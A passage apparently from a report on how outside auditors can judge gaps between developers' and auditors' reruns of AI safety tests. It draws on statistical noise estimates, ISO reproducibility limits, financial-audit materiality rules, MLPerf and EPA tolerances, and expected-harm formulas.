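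Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in real tests. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of an agent on 100 tasks at temperature 0. Nine tasks went from failure to success and six went the other way, so 15 outcomes changed but the number of successes rose by only three. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the typical net change is the square root of the number of changes, here 3.9. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the outcomes of 113 of 980 coding tasks changed between two runs. The same rule gives a typical net change of about 11 tasks, or 1.1 pp.

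Comparing item-by-item results from two runs gives an auditor a rough measure of the noise without dozens of repeats. The measure is unreliable when something, such as a slow server, shifts the results of many items in the same direction at once.

Prompts whose results vary between runs can still pose a risk even when the total is steady. For prompts that had produced at least one compliant reply, Larsen estimated how many tries it would take to get one. The median was two, so an attacker who was refused could often succeed by asking again.

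### A fixed test or a wider population

Whether 0.16 pp or 0.49 pp is the right yardstick depends on what the developer claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

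The distinction also applies to failure rates. "The model complied with 2.0% of our 1,000 requests" is a claim about a fixed test, and rerunning the same requests is the most precise way to check it. "The model complies with about 2% of harmful requests" is a claim about a population, so its uncertainty has to include the choice of requests. Rerunning the same requests would be weak evidence for the second claim, because the result would still be 2.0% if the developer had trained the model to refuse those 1,000 requests and few others.

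NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed test even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on the wider population of questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate the variation with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model gives each item $i$ its own probability of success $p_i$:

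$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the AI model's overall level, and $u_i$ is how much easier or harder question $i$ is than average. The spread of the $u_i$ gives the variance between questions. The variance within a question comes from treating each answer as a weighted coin toss with probability $p_i$.

Measuring variation between runs can reveal differences that an average hides. The AI models that NIST tested scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of logical validity. On the table problems, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the logic problems, their answers to each question were less consistent, and the questions differed less in difficulty. Reusing the same questions in a rerun would therefore remove more of the variation from the table test than from the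 logic test.

These models give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. The model above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve. A safety test in which 970 prompts never fail and 20 always do would fit that assumption badly, so an auditor should check the fit or rely on simple averages and repeats.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a practical reason to report the split. Failures that always occur on the same few tasks are much easier for a developer to fix than failures that turn up on different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

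### Agents and the computers they run on

Agent tests vary more, because a small early difference can change the steps the agent takes later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

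The standard deviations were between about 0.7 and 1.8 pp. Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% in one setup with a standard deviation of 1.1 pp, while the formula for fresh problems would give 2.15 pp. DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, compared with 2.1 pp from the formula. Reusing the same problems removed a much smaller share of the variation than in the 1,000-prompt example. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the results for both models support this conclusion.

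Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread and could change the score. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An auditor who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatability may not be measuring what the developer reported.

The computing resources available during a test can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it went over the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model at six resource levels, from strict limits to no limits. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to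 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

Providing up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the model could use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory, which made the test easier. SWE-bench was less sensitive, and five times the memory added only 1.54 percentage points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where removing the memory and time limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 percentage points, mostly because a handful of tasks no longer timed out.

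The auditor can list and match a fixed memory limit, which is a difference of method, but crashes and delays are harder to match. Anthropic's staff noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when busy, though they didn't measure this formally. Five repeats in one afternoon could miss that variation, so Anthropic recommends running tests at several times and on several days. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points until the setups are documented and matched.

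How the evaluator counts crashes can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded infrastructure failures from its analysis, and these made up roughly 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials. Counting such failures in a safety test would usually make the model look safer, because an agent that crashes has not completed the dangerous task and a model that never replies has not complied with the harmful request.

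Adding more tasks to a benchmark can't make up for testing too few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability score, which is the share of the variance in results that reflects real differences between the things being compared. The score was at least 0.935 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model scores by no more than about 0.10. Most of the benchmarks with detailed figures had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are uncertain.

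### The largest gap to expect by chance

Testing laboratories have long needed a simple rule for when two results are too far apart. The international standards body ISO provides one in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994). It applies under two sets of conditions. *Repeatability* concerns repeats in one laboratory with the same operator and equipment, and *reproducibility* concerns tests in different laboratories. The limits are

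$$r = 2.8\,\sigma_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = 2.8\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of a single result under each set of conditions. The factor comes from the same arithmetic as the 95% interval in the running example. With equal errors on both sides it is 1.96 × $\sqrt{2}$, or 2.77, which ISO rounds to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a rule of thumb.

For the 1,000 prompts above, the repeatability limit is 2.8 × 0.16, or about 0.44 pp. For the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, it would be about 2 to 5 pp.

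The reproducibility limit is the more relevant one for an outside rerun, because the auditor has its own servers, staff and perhaps its own judge. Let $\sigma_L$ be the standard deviation that comes from differences between evaluators. If each side averages $n$ runs, the limit for the gap is

$$2.8\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_L$ is 0.3 pp. The limit is then 0.95 pp with one run each and 0.85 pp with ten runs each. The drop is small because repeat runs don't reduce the differences between evaluators.

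Estimating $\sigma_L$ is difficult. ISO assumes that laboratories have already estimated it in a full experiment with an appreciable number of results. For a safety test, that would mean several evaluators running the same test on the same model. One developer and one auditor can't estimate it from their own disagreement, because that disagreement is what they want to judge. The auditor can get a partial estimate by varying its own judge, servers and dates, but this will probably understate the spread between organisations. The limits also rely on a roughly normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a model fails only a few times.

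Still, a rough limit would fill a gap in current guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It mainly covers capability tests, and advises evaluators to run several trials per item, compare early results with the developer's scores, and "investigate substantial discrepancies", but it gives no figure for "substantial".

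ISO treats a difference above the limit as suspect, along with all the measurements that produced it, including the auditor's. About 1 in 20 pairs of honestly reported results will differ by more than the limit by chance. A difference below the limit doesn't show that the two results agree closely enough. If the limit is 4 percentage points and readers would care about a difference of 1 point, the test is too noisy to show whether the results differ by that much.

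## Thresholds taken from financial auditing

A reproducibility limit shows how large a gap chance could produce, but not whether readers would care about a gap of that size. Before every audit, financial auditors have to set a figure for how large an error would matter to readers. An AI auditor could follow their procedure almost step by step, but the percentages they use are much harder to apply to AI evaluations.

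### The auditor's procedure

An auditor begins by setting materiality for the accounts as a whole. The PCAOB requires this to be a specified amount because the auditor uses it to plan how much testing to do. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $20 million, materiality set at 5% of profit would be $1 million.

Some accounts need a lower level. If the company does business with a firm that one of its directors owns, the auditor might set a level of $50,000 for those transactions because of the conflict of interest.

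The auditor then sets *tolerable misstatement*, the error it allows in any one account. It must be below overall materiality, because several small errors can add up to a material one and the auditor won't find every error. The PCAOB doesn't prescribe a percentage. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites research showing that the largest audit firms' manuals set it at 50% to 90% of overall materiality, which here means $500,000 to $900,000.

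The auditor has to reconsider these amounts if new information changes what would influence investors, and has to adjust its testing if the amounts come down. An AI auditor could adopt the same rule and still keep to the principle of fixing the threshold before the rerun. It would have good reason to lower the threshold if a regulator announced a 3% ceiling halfway through, but should not raise or lower it because of the size of the gap.

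Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), the auditor lists every error it finds except the clearly trivial ones, which must be of a smaller order of magnitude than materiality and inconsequential even when added together. It also estimates the total error in any population it sampled, not just the errors it found. It then judges whether the errors the company hasn't corrected are material, individually or in combination.

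For AI tests, estimating the total error can change whether a discrepancy exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the running example is 1 pp, or 10 failures per 1,000 requests. The auditor regrades a random 200 of the developer's 1,000 replies and finds three failures that the developer missed. Those three failures are 0.3 pp of the full test, but if the other 800 replies have errors at the same rate, the total is 15 failures, or 1.5 pp. Three errors are too few for a precise projection, so it would be sensible to regrade the other 800 replies.

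### Five percent of what?

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives two examples of a starting point in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 320* (2022). They are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities*, a guide from an accountancy body, lists common ranges:

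| Base | Common percentage |
|---|---|
| After-tax profit | 5–10% |
| Net assets | 2–5% |
| Total assets | 1–2% |
| Revenue | 0.5–1% |

Auditors use the lower end of a range when they think the risk of error is high. They apply smaller percentages to larger bases, which keeps the resulting amounts from differing too much. Some managers ignore this and apply 5% to every base. For the median company that Acito and colleagues studied, 5% of earnings was $3 million and 5% of assets was $84 million.

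This problem is more extreme for safety results. The 1.5 pp gap in the running example is 75% of the reported failure rate (2.0%) but about 1.5% of the reported refusal rate (98.0%). A 5% rule would set the threshold at 0.1 pp if the base is the failure rate and at 4.9 pp if it is the refusal rate.

Neither threshold is much use. With a threshold of 0.1 pp, one extra failure in 1,000 requests would reach it, and each side would need about 150,000 fresh requests to estimate the gap to within 0.1 pp. With a threshold of 4.9 pp, the true failure rate could be 6.9%, more than three times the reported 2%, without the discrepancy counting as material. The looser threshold would be easy to adopt by accident because developers often publish the success rate, which is the larger number. Anthropic's system card, for example, gives the share of harmless replies (94.67%) rather than the share of harmful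 ones.

The failure rate is the better base of the two because somebody has to deal with the failures. Ho (2024), in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, reports a similar point from a meeting of investor advisers. Joseph Grundfest, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described how people at the bank Wells Fargo could dismiss thousands of fake accounts as immaterial because the bank had millions of genuine ones. He called this "disastrous thinking". A model's failures can likewise look negligible when compared with all the harmful requests it refused.

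But a failure rate close to zero is an unstable base. For Claude, 5% of the API's failure rate would be 0.27 pp and 5% of the consumer app's would be 0.02 pp, so the safer product would get a threshold about eleven times as strict. Auditors have the same problem with companies that barely break even. The FRC suggests a steadier base, such as revenue, or a normalised profit based on past results. An AI auditor could use the average failure rate of the developer's recent models, or a fixed reference point such as a regulator's ceiling. With a ceiling of 3%, the 5% rule would give a threshold of 0.15 pp.

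That would fix the base, but there would still be no reason to choose 5%. Auditors have decades of experience with how investors interpret errors in profit, and nobody has comparable experience with errors in failure rates. The FRC also tells auditors to consider the common needs of users as a group and disregard those of specific individuals. This works for investors, who all want to know roughly the same thing, but regulators, deployers and insurers use a failure rate for different decisions.

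### Why a small error can still be material

By the late 1990s, regulators worried that companies were using the 5% rule to hide errors that were small but important. The SEC responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99. In it, the SEC's staff considered a company whose errors had inflated its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor had judged the errors immaterial because they were below 5%. The staff replied that a percentage may support a preliminary assumption but is "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality".

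The staff then listed nine considerations that could make a small error material. Most have a reasonable counterpart in AI safety results:

| Consideration in SAB 99 | Counterpart in a safety result |
|---|---|
| Whether the item allows precise measurement | The result is a simple count on a fixed test with automatic scoring |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | The reported failure rate fell from the last model to this one, but the true rate rose |
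| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | The model missed a safety target that the developer had announced |
| It turns a loss into income, or the reverse | The true score is on the other side of a capability threshold |
| It concerns an important part of the business | The error is in the results for biological weapons |
| It affects compliance with regulation | The true failure rate is above a legal ceiling |
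| It affects compliance with a loan agreement or other contract | The developer had promised a customer a maximum failure rate |
| It increases managers' pay | A bonus depends on the safety score or the release date |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The developer skipped a test that the law requires |

The capability threshold is probably the most useful of these. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virology task for which Anthropic's threshold is 0.80. If Anthropic had reported 0.79 by mistake, the error would have been only 2.5% of the score but would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. In accounting, the line between profit and loss is the same for every company, whereas an AI developer chooses its own capability thresholds and can move them. How much a crossing matters therefore depends on what the developer has committed to do about it, such as adding safeguards or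 delaying a release.

Small errors can also distort trends. If the previous model had a failure rate of 2.3% and the developer reports 2.0% for the new one, the new model appears to have improved. But if the reported rate is 0.4 percentage points too low, the true rate is 2.4%, which is worse than the previous model's.

An auditor can plan for some of these cases, but not all, by setting a lower threshold for results close to a legal ceiling or a capability threshold. The PCAOB concedes that auditors usually can't design tests to detect errors that are material only because of their nature. An auditor would find a hidden bonus scheme, for example, only while looking for something else, if at all.

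In the view of the SEC's staff, intent alone doesn't make a small error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, because managers who adjust a figure on purpose presumably believe that readers will care. The staff thought investors would be particularly concerned about managers who deliberately misstated earnings by just less than a percentage threshold. Any published threshold for safety results would create the same temptation. If developers know that auditors will overlook a discrepancy of 1 percentage point, one of them could understate its failure rate by 0.9 points every time.

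US law separately requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and an intentional error can break that rule even if it is immaterial. A similar duty for AI developers would require accurate logs of every test, however little an error affected the headline number.

### Adding errors up and cancelling them out

Auditors can easily add up errors in accounts because the errors are all in dollars and many of them affect the same profit figure. Safety results have no common unit, so a reviewer cannot add an error of 2 percentage points in a failure rate to an error of 0.05 in a virology score.

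Failures within one test can be added, though. Suppose the 1,000 requests cover ten policy areas with 100 requests each, and the threshold for the whole test is 10 failures. If the developer missed six failures in one area, that area's rate is wrong by 6 pp but the overall rate by only 0.6 pp. If it also missed six in another area, the overall error is 12 failures, or 1.2 pp, which is above the threshold. A tolerable misstatement of five failures per area would have led the auditor to investigate both. For an area such as chemical weapons, five missed failures would be far too many, so the auditor would set a separate, lower threshold, like the $50,000 for the director's firm.

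Errors can also cancel out. The SEC's staff wanted companies to consider each error separately before looking at the total, and did not accept that one error could offset another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit. Similarly, a developer might miss five failures on self-harm and wrongly count five safe replies about copyright as failures. The overall failure rate would be correct, but the self-harm figure would mislead anyone who relied on it.

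Even when tests use different units, an auditor can count how many gaps favour the developer. If ten gaps were independent and equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the developer about once in 1,000 times. The PCAOB asks auditors to look for this pattern in accounting estimates that are each reasonable but all push earnings the same way. Before treating the pattern in AI tests as a sign of bias, the auditor has to rule out a difference in judge models, because a judge model stricter than the developer's will make every gap favour the developer.

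The PCAOB also describes selective correction as a sign of bias, in which managers fix the errors that hurt their results and leave the ones that help. A developer could do this by repairing a grader that marks safe replies as harmful while ignoring one that marks harmful replies as safe. An auditor would need to see both the corrections the developer made and the ones it decided against.

### Should noisy tests get more leeway?

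The first consideration in the table, precision, can work in the company's favour. In a footnote, the SEC's staff quote an accounting standard under which the immaterial deviation "may increase as the attainable degree of precision decreases". A company can calculate almost exactly what it owes its suppliers, but it can only guess what a lawsuit will cost. The same error might be material in the first figure and immaterial in the second.

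If the allowed discrepancy in a safety test result grew in proportion to the standard error, developers would have a reason to keep their tests small. Suppose one developer tests 100 requests and another tests 10,000, and both models have a true failure rate of 2%. The standard errors are 1.4 and 0.14 percentage points, so the first developer would be allowed a discrepancy ten times as large despite testing a hundredth as many requests.

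The important word in the standard is "attainable". Nobody can know the outcome of a lawsuit before the court decides, but a developer can usually make a refusal test more precise by sending more requests, which is fairly cheap. Any allowance should therefore depend on the precision that a competent tester could reach at a reasonable cost, not the precision the developer achieved. Some leeway is easier to justify for tests of AI agents, since each run is expensive and scores can move by several percentage points between runs.

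A more basic objection to any allowance for imprecision is that materiality depends on what readers need to know. A regulator with a 3% ceiling needs to know whether the rate is above 3%, however hard it is to measure. When a test is too noisy to show this, the evidence is inconclusive, and raising the threshold until the discrepancy falls below it would hide that. Managers don't seem to give precision much thought either. About half of the explanations that Acito and colleagues read omitted at least one of the SEC's nine considerations, most often precision.

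### Measuring from the nearest end of a range

*ISA 540 (Revised)*, the international standard on auditing estimates, allows an auditor to set a range of reasonable figures when a single figure isn't practicable. A company's estimate ordinarily isn't a misstatement if it falls inside the range. If it falls outside, the misstatement is the distance to the nearest end. For example, if a company sets aside $4 million for a lawsuit and the auditor's range is $5 million to $9 million, the misstatement is $1 million, although the middle of the range is $3 million away.

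An AI auditor could use the 95% confidence interval of its rerun as the range. In the running example the interval runs from 2.36% to 4.64%, and the developer reported 2.0%, so the misstatement would be 0.36 pp instead of 1.5 pp. With a threshold of 1 pp, the auditor would find the discrepancy immaterial. The size of the rerun makes a great difference, even if the auditor finds a failure rate of 3.5% every time:

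| Requests in the rerun | 95% interval | Misstatement from a reported 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.70% to 5.30% | none |
| 1,000 | 2.36% to 4.64% | 0.36 pp |
| 4,000 | 2.93% to 4.07% | 0.93 pp |
| 10,000 | 3.14% to 3.86% | 1.14 pp |

The method resolves uncertainty in the developer's favor, and the results of a small rerun are very uncertain. A developer could therefore keep almost any discrepancy from being counted by limiting the auditor to a few hundred requests.

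These intervals also treat the developer's 2.0% as exact. That is fair if the developer claims to describe models in general use, because the auditor is then checking the claim against its own evidence. But the developer's figure is also a measurement, and the interval for the gap that accounts for both sides' errors starts at only 0.07 pp. The same two results can therefore give a misstatement of 1.5, 0.36 or 0.07 pp, depending on a convention that the auditor would have to choose in advance.

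In accounting, a range covers different reasonable methods and assumptions, and the auditor needs evidence that both ends are reasonable. A confidence interval isn't quite the same thing. The closest equivalent would be to score the same replies with several defensible judge models. If three judges put the failure rate at 2.6%, 3.1% and 3.5%, the range would be 2.6% to 3.5% and the misstatement 0.6 pp. Unlike a confidence interval, this range wouldn't shrink as the test got longer, and a developer couldn't widen it by restricting the number of requests.

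ISA 540 has two safeguards worth copying. First, an auditor's range for an estimate can be several times as wide as materiality, particularly in banking and insurance. When it is, the auditor should ask whether it has enough evidence and look more closely at how the company discloses the uncertainty. Second, the auditor should watch for company estimates that are repeatedly at the favourable end of the range, which isn't a misstatement by itself but is a reason to suspect bias.

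### What auditors and managers do in practice

Auditors rarely publish enough to show how they set materiality amounts, but the PCAOB collects the figures during inspections. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, analysed 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies by the eight largest firms. The amounts varied widely around 5% of pre-tax profit, but they weren't arbitrary, since the companies' income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in dollar terms.

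Choudhary and colleagues also compared audits whose materiality amounts were near the top of the normal range with audits that used stricter amounts. The looser audits had fewer hours of work, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. In extreme cases, looser materiality was also associated with more restatements, in which a company has to correct accounts it has already published. These correlations don't prove that loose thresholds cause bad accounts, and the PCAOB tends to inspect riskier audits. But they suggest that a loose threshold makes an audit cheaper and produces fewer findings, and a developer that pays its own auditor might welcome both.

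Managers apply materiality thresholds even more flexibly. Acito and colleagues read 108 exchanges from 2009 to 2015 in which the SEC's staff asked a company to explain why it had called an error immaterial. In half of the explanations that compared the error with earnings, the error was at least 23.7% of earnings in some period, and in three quarters it was at least 7.9%. The SEC asks about few errors and tends to pick large ones, so these figures overstate what is normal. In a wider set of errors that companies had treated as immaterial, the error still exceeded 5% in 25.9% of the corrected past years.

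Managers seldom hid the large percentages. They often argued that unusually low earnings in the period made the error look bigger than it was. This explanation was fair for about half of the periods above 5%. But when Acito and colleagues checked 69 such claims against the companies' other results, between 17% and 26% looked doubtful, and the SEC had challenged none of them. It challenged about 16% of the explanations overall. SAB 99 lists reasons why a small error may be material, but managers and the SEC also accept reasons for treating a large error as immaterial.

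Companies also leave many errors uncorrected. At the meeting that Ho describes, Choudhary presented figures for about 2,500 audits from 2004 to 2015. The company corrected none of the errors the auditor found in 41% of these audits, and it corrected all of them in only 10%. Fewer than 1% of companies left errors above the materiality amount, and 12% of those later had to restate their accounts.

Developers would have at least as much room for argument as these managers. They could say that server problems affected the rerun, that the judge was unusually strict or that the reported failure rate was too low to be a fair base. Some of these explanations would be true. An auditor can decide in advance which base to use, which exceptions to accept and what evidence each exception will need.

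### Fixed tolerances in other fields

Some organisations check self-reported results by rerunning the tests and applying a fixed tolerance. The MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems run AI models, and the companies that make the systems submit their own results. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (updated in 2022) sets out how an auditor checks them. The auditor first confirms that the hardware and software match the submission, then chooses which benchmarks to rerun. By convention, a 2% difference in speed counts as "materially different".

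A 2% rule works for speed because both runs use the same machine and code, and the base is a large, stable number. The rule would fail badly in the running example. Two percent of 20 failures is 0.4, so a rerun would have to find exactly 20 to pass. If the base were the 980 refusals, anything from 1 to 39 failures would pass, including the auditor's 35. MLPerf doesn't apply the 2% rule to the accuracy of the models' answers. Its auditor only checks that accuracy meets a set target, which is closer to enforcing a regulator's ceiling than to checking a reported result.

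MLPerf's review committee also uses the 2% figure when deciding whether to excuse a mistake in a submission. The cumulative effect on performance must be below 2%, the ranking of competitors must stay the same, and the company must correct the mistake next time. Because the limit is cumulative, companies can't collect many small exemptions. The ranking condition works like one of the SEC's qualitative considerations. The committee includes the companies' competitors, who have a strong interest in finding each other's mistakes. AI developers don't yet review each other's safety results in this way.

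US fuel-economy testing handles discrepancies differently. Carmakers test their own vehicles, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can check them. The federal regulation *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* (eCFR) requires manufacturers to test some vehicles a second time to confirm the first result. If the two results differ by 3% or more, the manufacturer must test again or accept the lower figure. If the third result also differs by 3% or more from both earlier ones, the manufacturer must run a fourth test or accept the lowest of the three.

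The 3% applies only to the manufacturer's own repeats. When the EPA does the testing, the agency's head decides whether there is a disparity, and the agency can run up to four tests to find two results that agree. If no two agree, it rejects the vehicle's data. If a manufacturer's results overall don't match the EPA's closely enough, the agency can reject everything the manufacturer has submitted until the cause is found.

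This system is attractive for safety results because exceeding the tolerance leads to more testing before anyone reaches a verdict. The developer in the running example could accept 3.5% as its published failure rate or pay for a third test. Accepting the worse result would settle the matter quickly, without anyone having to prove fault.

The drawback is that the worse of two honest results overstates the failure rate, on average by about 0.56 standard errors if both results have the same standard error. At a true rate of 2%, that is about 0.8 pp when each side tests 100 requests and 0.08 pp when each tests 10,000. A developer that wants to reduce this overstatement therefore has a reason to run larger tests and let the auditor do the same, whereas giving noisy tests more leeway creates the opposite incentive.

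## Deriving a threshold from expected harm or from a decision

The accountants' 5% and MLPerf's 2% come from experience with other kinds of error, and neither is based on the consequences of a model giving a harmful reply. An auditor can base a threshold on those consequences by working out how much extra harm a gap implies, or by asking whether the corrected result would change a decision.

### Converting a gap into expected harm

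Suppose people make $N$ relevant attempts to misuse a model each year, and the average failure causes $h$ units of harm. If the true failure rate is higher than the reported one, then

$$\text{extra harm per year} = N \times \text{gap} \times h$$

If the people who rely on the report would accept at most $T$ units of extra harm that it didn't tell them about, the materiality threshold $m$ is the gap that produces exactly that amount:

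$$m = \frac{T}{N \times h}$$

With 200,000 attempts a year, one unit of harm per failure and a limit of 2,000 units of extra harm a year, $m$ is 2,000 / 200,000, or 1 pp. In the running example, the reported 2.0% implies 4,000 units of harm a year. A true gap of 1.5 pp would add 3,000, which is over the limit. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.07 to 2.93 pp, so the extra harm could plausibly be from 140 to 5,860 units.

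A unit could be one fraud victim or $1,000 of losses, as long as $h$ and $T$ use the same unit. Unlike a percentage rule, the formula gives the same answer whether the developer reports failures (2.0%) or refusals (98.0%), because the gap is 1.5 pp either way.

$T$ is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so it can't be calculated, and developers seldom publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. An auditor who has no $T$ can still take any proposed threshold and calculate how much unreported harm it would allow. In this example, a threshold of 1 pp would allow up to 2,000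 units a year, and readers can judge whether they accept that much.

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the test prompts resemble real attempts. Suppose half of the test prompts ask for help with fraud, where the true gap is 3 pp, and the other half ask about weapons, where it is zero. The overall gap is 1.5 pp. If fraud makes up only 10% of real attempts, the gap in actual use is 0.3 pp and the extra harm is 600 units, well under the limit. If fraud makes up 90%, the gap is 2.7 pp and the extra harm is 5,400 units. An auditor who knows the real mix can calculate the harm for each type of request and add the results.

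The harm per failure also has to be estimated for the extra failures, which may be milder or worse than the ones the developer reported. If the auditor's 15 extra failures were mostly mild, such as replies that discouraged drug use but gave some procedural detail, $h$ might be 0.2, and the extra harm would again be 600 units.

$N$ and the failure rate must use the same unit. The running example measures failures per request, so $N$ has to be a number of requests. If $N$ were a number of people who each tried ten times, the relevant rate would be the chance that a person succeeds at least once. If the tries are independent, that chance is 18% at a failure rate of 2.0% and 30% at 3.5%, a gap of about 12 pp.

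The formula treats $N$ as fixed, although people may make more attempts once they hear that a model is easy to misuse. It also counts only harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, so a person who could have found the same instructions with a search engine adds nothing to $h$. Finally, it assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, which is reasonable for fraud but not for replies that could each enable a catastrophe. Those need a stricter threshold.

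### If N or h is wrong by a factor of ten

The threshold depends on $N$ and $h$ only through their product, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect:

| True value of $N \times h$ | Correct threshold | Harm that a 1 pp threshold would let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 pp | 200 units |
| 200,000 (as assumed) | 1 pp | 2,000 units |
| 2,000,000 | 0.1 pp | 20,000 units |

If both estimates are ten times too low, the correct threshold is 0.01 pp, and testing for a gap that small would take roughly 15 million requests on each side. If both are ten times too high, the correct threshold is 100 pp, and no error in the failure rate could be material.

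Tenfold errors are quite likely. The developer can count misuse requests in its logs, but only those its filters recognise, and an outside auditor may not see the logs at all. $N$ also depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to cyberattacks and multiplies it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower if the developer vets its customers, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, a threshold of 1 pp would become 10 pp. The paper's factors are guesses, though, and measuring them would require data such as how often unsuitable customers pass the vetting.

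### Probability times magnitude in Basic v. Levinson

US courts weigh uncertain events in a similar way in securities cases. In 1976, Combustion Engineering began talks with Basic Incorporated about a possible merger. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then announced the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold between the first denial and the announcement sued, arguing that the denials had kept the share price down.

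In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when merger talks that might fail are material. Basic wanted a clear rule that talks are not material until the companies have agreed on the deal's price and structure. The Court rejected this rule and balanced the probability of the merger against its magnitude, an approach it took from earlier appeals court rulings. A buyout is the most important event for a small company, so talks about one can be material even when they will probably fail.

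Expected harm combines probability and magnitude in the same way as the test in *Basic v. Levinson*, but the case is only an analogy. The Court adopted the test only for merger talks and said it was not addressing other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. It also cited an advisory committee's warning that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula. Choi (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, points out that the Court never said how large the product of probability and magnitude has to be, whether $1 million or $10 million, for example. An auditor who uses the expected-harm formula has to set that minimum, $T$.

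Choi also warns of hindsight bias, where jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. An auditor who estimated $N$ and $h$ just after a well-publicised attack could make the same mistake, which is another reason to set the threshold before the rerun.

In the same ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a false statement has to concern something significant before investors can sue over it. It therefore rejected the appeals court's view that Basic's denials made the talks material simply because the talks made the denials untrue. By the same reasoning, a wrong number in a system card isn't material just because the developer chose to publish it.

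### Scores that are not rates of harm

The formula needs a failure rate per attempt, which a biology quiz doesn't provide. If a rerun gives 55% instead of the reported 50%, the model answered one more question in twenty correctly. Answering a quiz question causes no harm, so there is no $N$ to multiply by.

To connect quiz scores to harm, Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. Existing tests mostly cover planning and other steps where the main obstacle is information. There are no agreed AI tests for the later stages with the most serious potential consequences. If a higher quiz score meant that the chance of getting through the planning stage was 90% instead of 80%, the overall chance of success would be an eighth higher. That increase would be 0.1 percentage points if the attacker had a 1% chance of completing all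 five other stages, but 0.001 percentage points if that chance were 0.01%. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a number.

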